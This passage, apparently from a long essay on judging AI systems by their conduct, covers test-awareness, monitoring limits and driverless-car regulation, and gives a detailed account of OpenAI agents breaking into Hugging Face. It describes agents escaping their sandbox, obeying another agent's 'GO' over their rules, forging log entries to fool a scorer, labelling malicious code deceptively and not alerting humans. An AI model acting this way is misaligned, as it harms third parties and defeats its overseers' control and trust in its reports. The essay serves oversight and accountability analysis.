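The models had a better excuse in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which an outside firm's instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The firm had mistakenly connected them to the open internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". According to a later system card, it has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low.

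Newer models behaved better when researchers repeated the AISI test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Both explanations predict the same good results, so repeating the test would not show which is right.

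### Taking the test onto the road

Road testing caught Volkswagen because the company's software recognised only the laboratory test and treated everything else as ordinary driving. The engineers from West Virginia therefore only had to avoid reproducing the laboratory test, and did not have to pass as commuters.

A model could follow the opposite rule and behave well unless it had clear signs of being in real use. A deployed model may find many such signs, such as a customer's untidy files, months of correspondence or a payment that actually arrives. UK AISI has developed a tool that makes its tests look more like real deployment. The tool should expose a model that behaves well only in obvious tests, but it may not expose one that misbehaves only when it has clear signs that the work is real.

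To catch the second kind, reviewers have to look at real work. Suppose a firm records everything its AI agent does for customers and, once the work is finished, picks jobs to review at random. The agent cannot tell which jobs will be reviewed, because nobody has chosen them yet. The reviewed jobs are then a fair sample of all the jobs, so reviewers can use them to estimate how the agent behaves in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns tests that a system can recognise.

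The CIA could never have reviewed Ames in this way, but Anthropic did something close to it after the four incidents, when it searched about 481 million of its test and training records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is the council's problem of ten spies on a far larger scale, with about 2.3 million flagged records for each incident. The review was manageable because a machine did the reading and because there was a second, more careful check, which the polygraph lacks. However, one Claude model was checking the work of others and might share their blind spots.

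Reviewing real work finds harm only after it has happened. A small sample will miss rare misconduct, and no sample can include situations that have not yet come up. An agent may also behave well because it knows it is being recorded. Ames carried several pounds of secret documents out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the agency no longer checked what its staff took out. An agent that behaves only while the recording continues would be safe to employ under those conditions, but it would not be aligned.

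### Documents and witnesses

Ames wrote to the KGB and Volkswagen's engineers wrote to one another because they had to coordinate, and their messages recorded what they were doing. An AI agent's written reasoning can provide a similar record, but it is becoming less informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected.

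There were also people at Volkswagen who asked for the switch, wrote it, and eventually told the regulators about it. If a model learns during training to behave differently when it detects no sign of being watched, there may be no such people. Its developers could hand over every email and answer every question honestly without revealing the switch, because they would not know about it. They could still testify reliably about what they saw in testing and what they decided to do about it.

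Investigators can also question the model. Mythos 5's answers contradicted its own excuse, whereas Ames's examiners got no such contradiction from him. But a model that conceals its behaviour might also lie about it, so its admissions are stronger evidence than its denials.

Records that the agent cannot alter are a safer source. Ames told colleagues that his wife's family was rich, but he couldn't change the dates on his bank statements. An employer can compare an agent's account of its work with the bank's record of payments or the supplier's record of orders. Such checks would not expose an agent that had not yet done anything wrong. Ames's spying involved lunches and cash payments that left traces, whereas an AI system with a bad disposition may leave no trace of it until it acts.

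### Looking inside

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of tests. Volkswagen's regulators had a partial equivalent to this access. Experts could extract a car's software and find the code that detected the test, but nobody can yet do the same with a language model.

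The available methods are closer to a polygraph, because they pick up internal signs that tend to accompany a state such as suspicion. Their great advantage is that a researcher can change the state and see what happens to the behaviour, as in the experiment on Mythos Preview. But like a polygraph, they may miss the state a researcher is looking for, and a clean reading may persuade people to stop checking. After a clean reading, a developer would still need to review what the model did in ordinary use, just as the CIA still needed to look at Ames's bank accounts after he passed a polygraph in 1991.

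## Driverless cars: a human standard applied to a machine

Lawmakers have gone further in working out how to judge driverless cars by their conduct than they have with any other AI system. A driverless taxi does most of its driving in front of other people, and its crashes leave dents, police reports and insurance claims. Britain and California both judge it by rules written for human drivers, without having to decide whether its software has intentions.

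One night in September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody at the wheel. The car was a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers could only ticket a human driver, so they told the company about the mistake and let the car go.

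The officers lacked only someone to hold responsible. They knew the car had broken the rule, because a U-turn is illegal whatever the driver was thinking.

### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it passes the *self-driving test*. Its makers must have intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels *autonomously* if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road, ready to step in at once. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass for city streets in dry weather but fail for a motorway in snow.

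The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle drives "safely". The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall. British law already treats people as careless drivers if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, which applies negligence law's reasonable person test to driving.

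A car commits a *traffic infraction* if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Some offences depend on the driver's state of mind, but under the Act officials must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of this hypothetical person. Running a red light is therefore an infraction, because the offence requires no proof of what the driver knew. A car cannot commit an infraction based on an offence that requires proof of the driver's mental state.

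In 1967 Parliament required juries to decide what a murder defendant had actually foreseen. For driverless cars, it told officials not to consider foresight. The two decisions are consistent because a car's infraction is a reason to act against a company, and nobody is imprisoned or disgraced for it.

That company is the *authorised self-driving entity*, and every authorised vehicle must have one at all times. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. A public register records its name. Some cars will still carry a person who can take over when the car signals them to. Under section 47 of the Act, that person generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself.

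After a single infraction, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent similar ones, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The secretary can also suspend the authorisation temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate. The heaviest penalties are for dishonesty. Giving officials false safety information, or withholding information they have required, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to fourteen years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty of it.

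### Ten principles

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) contains the first draft of the safety principles. The department had asked the public and the industry what careful and competent driving meant, and held six workshops. People mostly described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom mentioned crash rates. The department grouped the answers into five kinds of behaviour and added some requirements of its own.

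| Behaviour or aim | Draft principles |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including at roadworks and diversions |
| Controlling the vehicle | 2. Keep control at all times, even in unexpected events |
| Anticipating hazards | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards in good time |
| Adapting to conditions | 4. Adjust to the road and the weather |
| Dealing with other people | 5. Behave predictably and signal clearly |
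| | 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk |
| | 8. Respond safely to instructions from the emergency services |
| Making the roads safer | 6. Improve safety for everyone, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group |
| Requirements specific to machines | 9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design |
| | 10. Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate |

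In 2022 the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart put forward three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, and the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The Department for Transport rejected the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also rejected anything above careful and competent, because nobody had defined or measured a higher standard and requiring one might delay cars that would save lives. A draft United Nations regulation uses a phrase much like "careful and competent", so manufacturers could prepare for one standard in many countries.

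Some people wanted a numerical safety target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and that collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise it. It proposes to judge the car's behaviour instead, using simulations, test tracks and trials on public roads. Two government agencies have already developed a set of behavioural tests modelled on driving examiners' methods.

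The department expects that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver in these tests, the whole fleet will be about as safe as such drivers. It is inferring a disposition from acts. As with medical examinations, this inference is riskier for software than for people, because software may lack basic abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as knowing not to drive on with somebody trapped under the car.

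Monitoring after authorisation is meant to catch problems that the tests miss. The Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish its conclusions every year. Ministers can also make police forces and councils report incidents, so not all the evidence has to come from the companies. However, the department has not yet decided what to measure.

The chosen standard will make that decision harder. Suppose that drivers in a city average four crashes per million miles and the careful, competent ones average two. A driverless car with three would make the roads safer but still fail the standard. To find this out, officials would need the careful drivers' crash rate, but crash records include everyone. The tenth principle addresses this problem by requiring comparisons to use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, but somebody still has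 to identify those drivers and count their crashes.

None of the draft's ten principles covers explainability, so a car could satisfy them all even if nobody could explain why it acted as it did. The department thinks other parts of the rules can deal with explainability better.

### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September. The next day, the industry body ITS UK welcomed the draft as a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The London Assembly Transport Committee was more sceptical in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October. It pointed out that operators base their safety claims on American cities, and remained unconvinced that the results would carry over to London's streets. San Francisco's former transport director had questioned the claims even for his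 own city.

Parliament must approve the final statement before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the new scheme. Meanwhile, the government can issue permits for driverless taxi services, though in London it needs the consent of the city's transport authority. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that nobody had yet used this permit scheme. London's first robotaxis, which passengers book through Uber, run under an ordinary private hire licence, which legally requires a human driver.

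### California gives the company a ticket

California has far more driverless cars than Britain and has had to deal with them sooner. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. According to a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the department, or 24 if the officer thought the driving put people at risk. A company that doesn't pass on a notice can lose its permit.

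Unlike a driver's ticket, the notice mainly serves to build a record of the fleet. If a commuter makes an illegal U-turn, a fine may persuade her not to do it again. A thousand Waymo cars run much the same software, so if one makes an illegal U-turn, the others might too. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly tough measures, up to suspending or revoking the company's licence. The new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

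An officer can report only what she sees. The companies hold the video and the logs, and California had already dealt with a company that was not fully frank about them.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, as it was designed to do after a side impact. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries.

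Cruise's staff already knew about the dragging when they met the Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. Lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. The staff had trouble playing it over a poor internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The department said it saw footage only up to the first stop and learned the rest from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

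On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without drivers. Its main reasons were that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

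The dragging showed a defect that engineers might have fixed in weeks, and Cruise did recall its cars to update the software. Omitting information did more lasting damage, because officials then had reason to doubt everything else the company had told them. A company can make any safety record look good by leaving out its worst incident. Anyone who uses a company's figures to judge its cars is therefore also judging its honesty, and Britain's prison sentences for false safety information are meant to make those figures safer to rely on.

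### How many miles are enough?

Even with perfectly honest figures, it takes a great deal of driving to show that fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a car has a small probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, a company must drive so far that a car with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

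n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this formula to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. People were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Just to show that it was no worse than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. To have a good chance of showing that the cars were 20 percent better, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

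For more common events, the same formula gives much shorter distances.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, as counted in a 2026 independent study | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 |
| Crash with an injury, as estimated from Waymo's 2026 figures | About 3.8 per million miles | 790,000 |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

### Waymo's record

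Ten years after that paper, Waymo has nearly covered the distance. Loupia (2026) reported in September, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, that the company's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, with a fleet far larger than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars.

The total would be nearly enough if nobody had died. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo had done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death in the record, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the distance required rises to roughly 435 million miles. The national rate is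 also an imperfect comparison for Waymo, because it includes fast rural roads, where deaths are more common, and Waymo drives mostly in cities.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

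Waymo chose the method behind these comparisons, so an outside check is valuable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain. Results can still differ between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

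As with Utah's prescription chatbot, the record also covers many versions of the software, but the formula assumes that r never changes. If officials restarted the count after every update, no version would ever reach 275 million miles. Restarting would hardly matter for ordinary crashes, because a large fleet can drive another million miles within days. To judge the risk of deaths, officials have to rely on the developer's own testing and hope that updates mostly improve safety.

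### Off the freeway

On 11 November 2026, the California department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Safety problems had already stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California once that year. The order covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had been using freeways.

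This is consistent with the crash figures, because a car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be much worse at roadworks, which are a small part of its driving. In that case, the average understates the risk to someone laying cones on Route 101. The department acted before the problem had caused many injuries, and it restricted the cars where they were failing while letting them continue on city streets. Britain's scheme would allow the same response, because each authorisation lists the places and circumstances it covers.

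The ban also shows that a verdict on a disposition may hold only for familiar conditions. Hundreds of millions of miles of driving had given officials good grounds to predict how Waymo's cars would drive across San Francisco, but much weaker grounds to predict what they would do when workers had closed a freeway lane. People also drive less well in unfamiliar conditions, but most of them understand that a row of cones marks a closed lane.

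### Why the method works for cars

Officials can reach a useful verdict on a robotaxi because of several facts about driving. These facts are easiest to see by comparing a robotaxi with a different kind of AI system. Suppose an accounting firm gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its email and its clients' files, and permission to make payments.

Driving is a bounded task. Roads vary a great deal, but the car only has to steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and a published code covers most of what it should do. The accounting firm's agent might prepare a tax return, negotiate an office lease and write some software in one day, and no comparable code covers all of that. Good tax returns would be even weaker evidence of how it negotiates than city driving was of how a car handles freeways, and the firm couldn't list in advance all the kinds of work for which it would need separate evidence.

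Robotaxis also produce evidence quickly. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or 51,000 a day. If a ride ends in a crash, somebody usually knows within minutes. Some of an agent's mistakes are just as obvious, such as software that won't run. But a false statement in a tax return may surface in an audit three years later, or never. The firm could therefore complete a thousand jobs without a complaint and still not know how many had gone well.

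Police forces and insurers have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, which gives officials a baseline. No comparable figures exist for how often bookkeepers mislead a client or read files they shouldn't. The firm could ask its staff to do some of the agent's routine jobs and compare the error rates. That would not provide a baseline for rare misconduct, since staff seldom commit it while their employer is measuring them.

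A robotaxi also has a number plate and a known operator. Responsibility for the agent might be split between the developer of the model, another company that built it into an accounting product, and the firm that gave it access to the bank account. Anyone can also download an openly available model and run it without telling a regulator. Lawmakers could do more about this than about the other difficulties. For example, they could require a named company to answer for every agent that makes payments, as the Act does for every authorised car, though they would still have trouble finding people who ignored the rule.

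Officials judging driverless cars have two further advantages. Most of the evidence about Waymo comes from real journeys, so it would change little even if the cars could recognise a test and behave differently during it. A single crash, however terrible, usually harms only a few people, so officials can learn from crashes as they occur. If an AI agent's first serious failure could empty thousands of bank accounts, its supervisors could not wait for enough failures to estimate a failure rate.

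The accounting firm could improve its position by giving the agent one job, such as matching suppliers' invoices to orders. The firm would discover most mistakes within weeks, through its bank statements or from its suppliers. To be 95 percent confident that the agent gets fewer than one invoice in 10,000 wrong, the firm would need to see it handle about 30,000 in a row correctly. The firm would then know a good deal about how the agent handles invoices but almost nothing about what it would do with the firm's email.

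## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

An accounting firm cannot foresee everything a general-purpose agent might do with its email, but if something goes wrong, investigators can try to work out what the agent did and why. In August 2026, three outside researchers reported on about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, roughly 700 of which had taken part in a break-in at another company. Like a court, the researchers relied on records and statements made at the time.

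### The break-in

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

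According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert on OpenAI's network prompted an inquiry, which traced the break-in to OpenAI's models on 20 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

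### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

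Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates to examine, supplied the data and could redact almost anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note a gap, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest.

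Unlike a judge, METR also depends on good relations with the parties it investigates to get its next case. The investigators admit they knew that their report might discourage other AI developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

Their two main sources were the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its *written reasoning*, the notes a model writes to itself as it works.

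OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. A judge in a lawsuit could have ordered OpenAI to hand over the rest, but the investigators could only ask. OpenAI agreed, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. When they repeated the check, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. By the formula used earlier for crash records, they could be 95 percent confident that agents outside the set wrote fewer than about 5 percent of the messages.

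### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and Hugging Face was not part of the exercise, so the agents broke the rules regardless of what they were thinking. The investigators read the agents' reasoning to decide what they knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another observed that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

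Prosecutors trying to prove *mens rea* seldom have statements this clear. Some of the agents' conduct also supports these statements. One agent found login details for an email account and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. At least some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, even while using a system they had broken into.

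It is less clear how many agents understood this. Only 10 to 30 transcripts were searched for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. Even if all 30 had shown such signs, as many as a tenth of the agents could have thought the attack was allowed.

Other agents may have mistaken a message for an order, since OpenAI had trained its agents to work together on some tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, noting excitedly that authorization had arrived. If an employee offered this excuse, a jury would ask whether he believed his colleague could authorize a burglary. The investigators had no mandate to find out whether training explained the agents' obedience.

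The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted one. One agent reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed passwords.

### What were they after?

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes.

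OpenAI gives more weight to the simpler motive of looking up solutions online. It calls the agents' attempts to do this "a primary driver" of the incident, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most of these agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
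|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check its choices carefully and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

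A criminal court usually would not need to establish motive, because a burglar who knows the house isn't his is guilty whether he came for the jewellery or the cash. But anyone trying to predict what the agents would do next needs to know why they acted as they did. If they attack other systems only when stuck on an impossible task, OpenAI can remove such tasks or train its models to give up, but those remedies will not be enough if the agents collect passwords wherever they find them.

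OpenAI has good evidence for the first explanation, and it doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the 898 tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Still, the 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and passwords are a reason to doubt that impossible tasks explain everything.

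### Written reasoning as testimony

An agent's written reasoning is more like a diary kept during the crime than like the testimony of a defendant, who knows what is at stake and has had months to prepare. American courts often accept what a person said at the time about his intentions as evidence of those intentions, partly because he had less opportunity to invent a story.

The agents also don't seem to have been writing for an audience. They worked hard to alter the records of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, which was far more incriminating. One wondered whether anybody logged its thoughts. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. A model that has never been rewarded or penalized for what it writes in its reasoning has less reason to write something false there.

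A model's reasoning may omit whatever produced its behaviour, just as an honest diarist can be wrong about why he acted. The agent's remark about an impossible task and busy peers might give the cause of its decision, or it might equally be a plausible sentence to write before an attack it would have joined anyway.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by putting the same model back in the same situation, with either a solvable task or an empty message board, and seeing whether it still attacked. But about 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could read the records it left but could not run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

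The investigators found only rare and weak signs of the agents reasoning about how to deceive humans. That is mildly reassuring, but UK AISI found that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Actions can also be deceptive when the written reasoning never mentions deception. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under the label "isolated diagnostics".

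### Forged records

A party that relies on a document in court may have to show that the document is genuine. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had forged some of the entries. The forged entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or a result that the command had not produced. The agents hoped to convince an imagined scorer that they had earned their codes honestly.

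All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. However, a skilful forgery would be hard to find, and their first search for deception had missed even the obvious ones. They did not learn until their third visit that the forgeries had succeeded. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have treated the affected transcripts as accurate.

Wijk and colleagues found no half-successful attempts at forgery. They argue that agents capable of large, undetectable forgeries would probably have left some behind. The transcripts can also be checked against other records. If an agent had forged its own transcript, its messages would still have been on the board, where other agents had read and answered them. Hugging Face reports that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access that day.

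The message board is an imperfect check because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the computers that held it. Hugging Face's records are more like the bank statements that exposed Aldrich Ames, because another organisation kept them. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' accounts for the technical details of the break-in.

### An expert witness from the same family

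Most of the transcripts were very long, and three people could not have read them all in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. Copies of the same model made up the other 5 percent of the attackers.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described the "isolated diagnostics" label without making clear that the label was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but cannot rule them out, and they worry that reading about agents that colluded might have encouraged the model to do the same.

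In court, the other side can question an expert about his methods and loyalties and call its own expert. A judge would also be wary of an expert closely related to someone who took part in the crime. Using an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents raised a similar problem. The investigators could have reduced it by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model, or by including some whose contents they already knew and counting the mistakes. Anthropic's search of its own records had the same weakness, because Claude checked the work of other Claude models.

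The model did not read the agents' messages reliably, which most affects the counts of motives because they come almost entirely from the model. Other findings have more support, since Hugging Face confirmed the break-in independently and the investigators read many of the messages themselves.

### From acts to a disposition

| Question | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents break into Hugging Face? | Message board, transcripts, Hugging Face's records | Established |
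| Did they know it was out of bounds? | Written reasoning and some conduct | Established for some agents, but not how many |
| Why did they do it? | Written reasoning, sorted by an AI model | Inferred |
| Did they try to deceive people? | A few misleading labels, little written reasoning | Uncertain |
| Would they do worse elsewhere? | None | Not attempted |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | None from the investigators | Not attempted |

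According to The Decoder, METR had said shortly before the investigation that a full inquiry into such an incident would require outside researchers to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier cases and interview staff. It said this could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues managed only the interviews, and they did not try to decide whether either model was aligned in general.

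Their evidence bears on the question, because one clear failure can disprove a claim of reliability that no number of successes can prove. Copies of the research model knowingly broke the rules of their task, so the model was not aligned in the sense used here. It is much harder to say how often the model would misbehave, or in what circumstances. Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90 percent joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so they were not independent trials. The transcripts also cover only agents that found the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched.

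OpenAI's findings suggest that the setting greatly affects how a model behaves. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards on the models its customers use. In a later version of the exercise, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that forbidden probing of its systems increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then rewarded this behaviour.

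### Who answered for it

OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some of its training of new models and strengthened the barriers around its tests. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. It had similar monitors at the time but was not running them on these tests.

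OpenAI had other warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board. Courts have had trouble with cases like this, where different employees hold different pieces of knowledge and a court must combine them to attribute the whole to the company.

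A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit relies on a California law in force since January. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. In November the state of California also sued, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

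The new law rules out one of OpenAI's defences, but it may not settle the nonprofit's case. The hacking statute that the nonprofit invokes covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. The agents' reasoning is strong evidence that some of them knew they had no permission, but OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack while it was happening. A court might still have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as the company's, as an employee's can.

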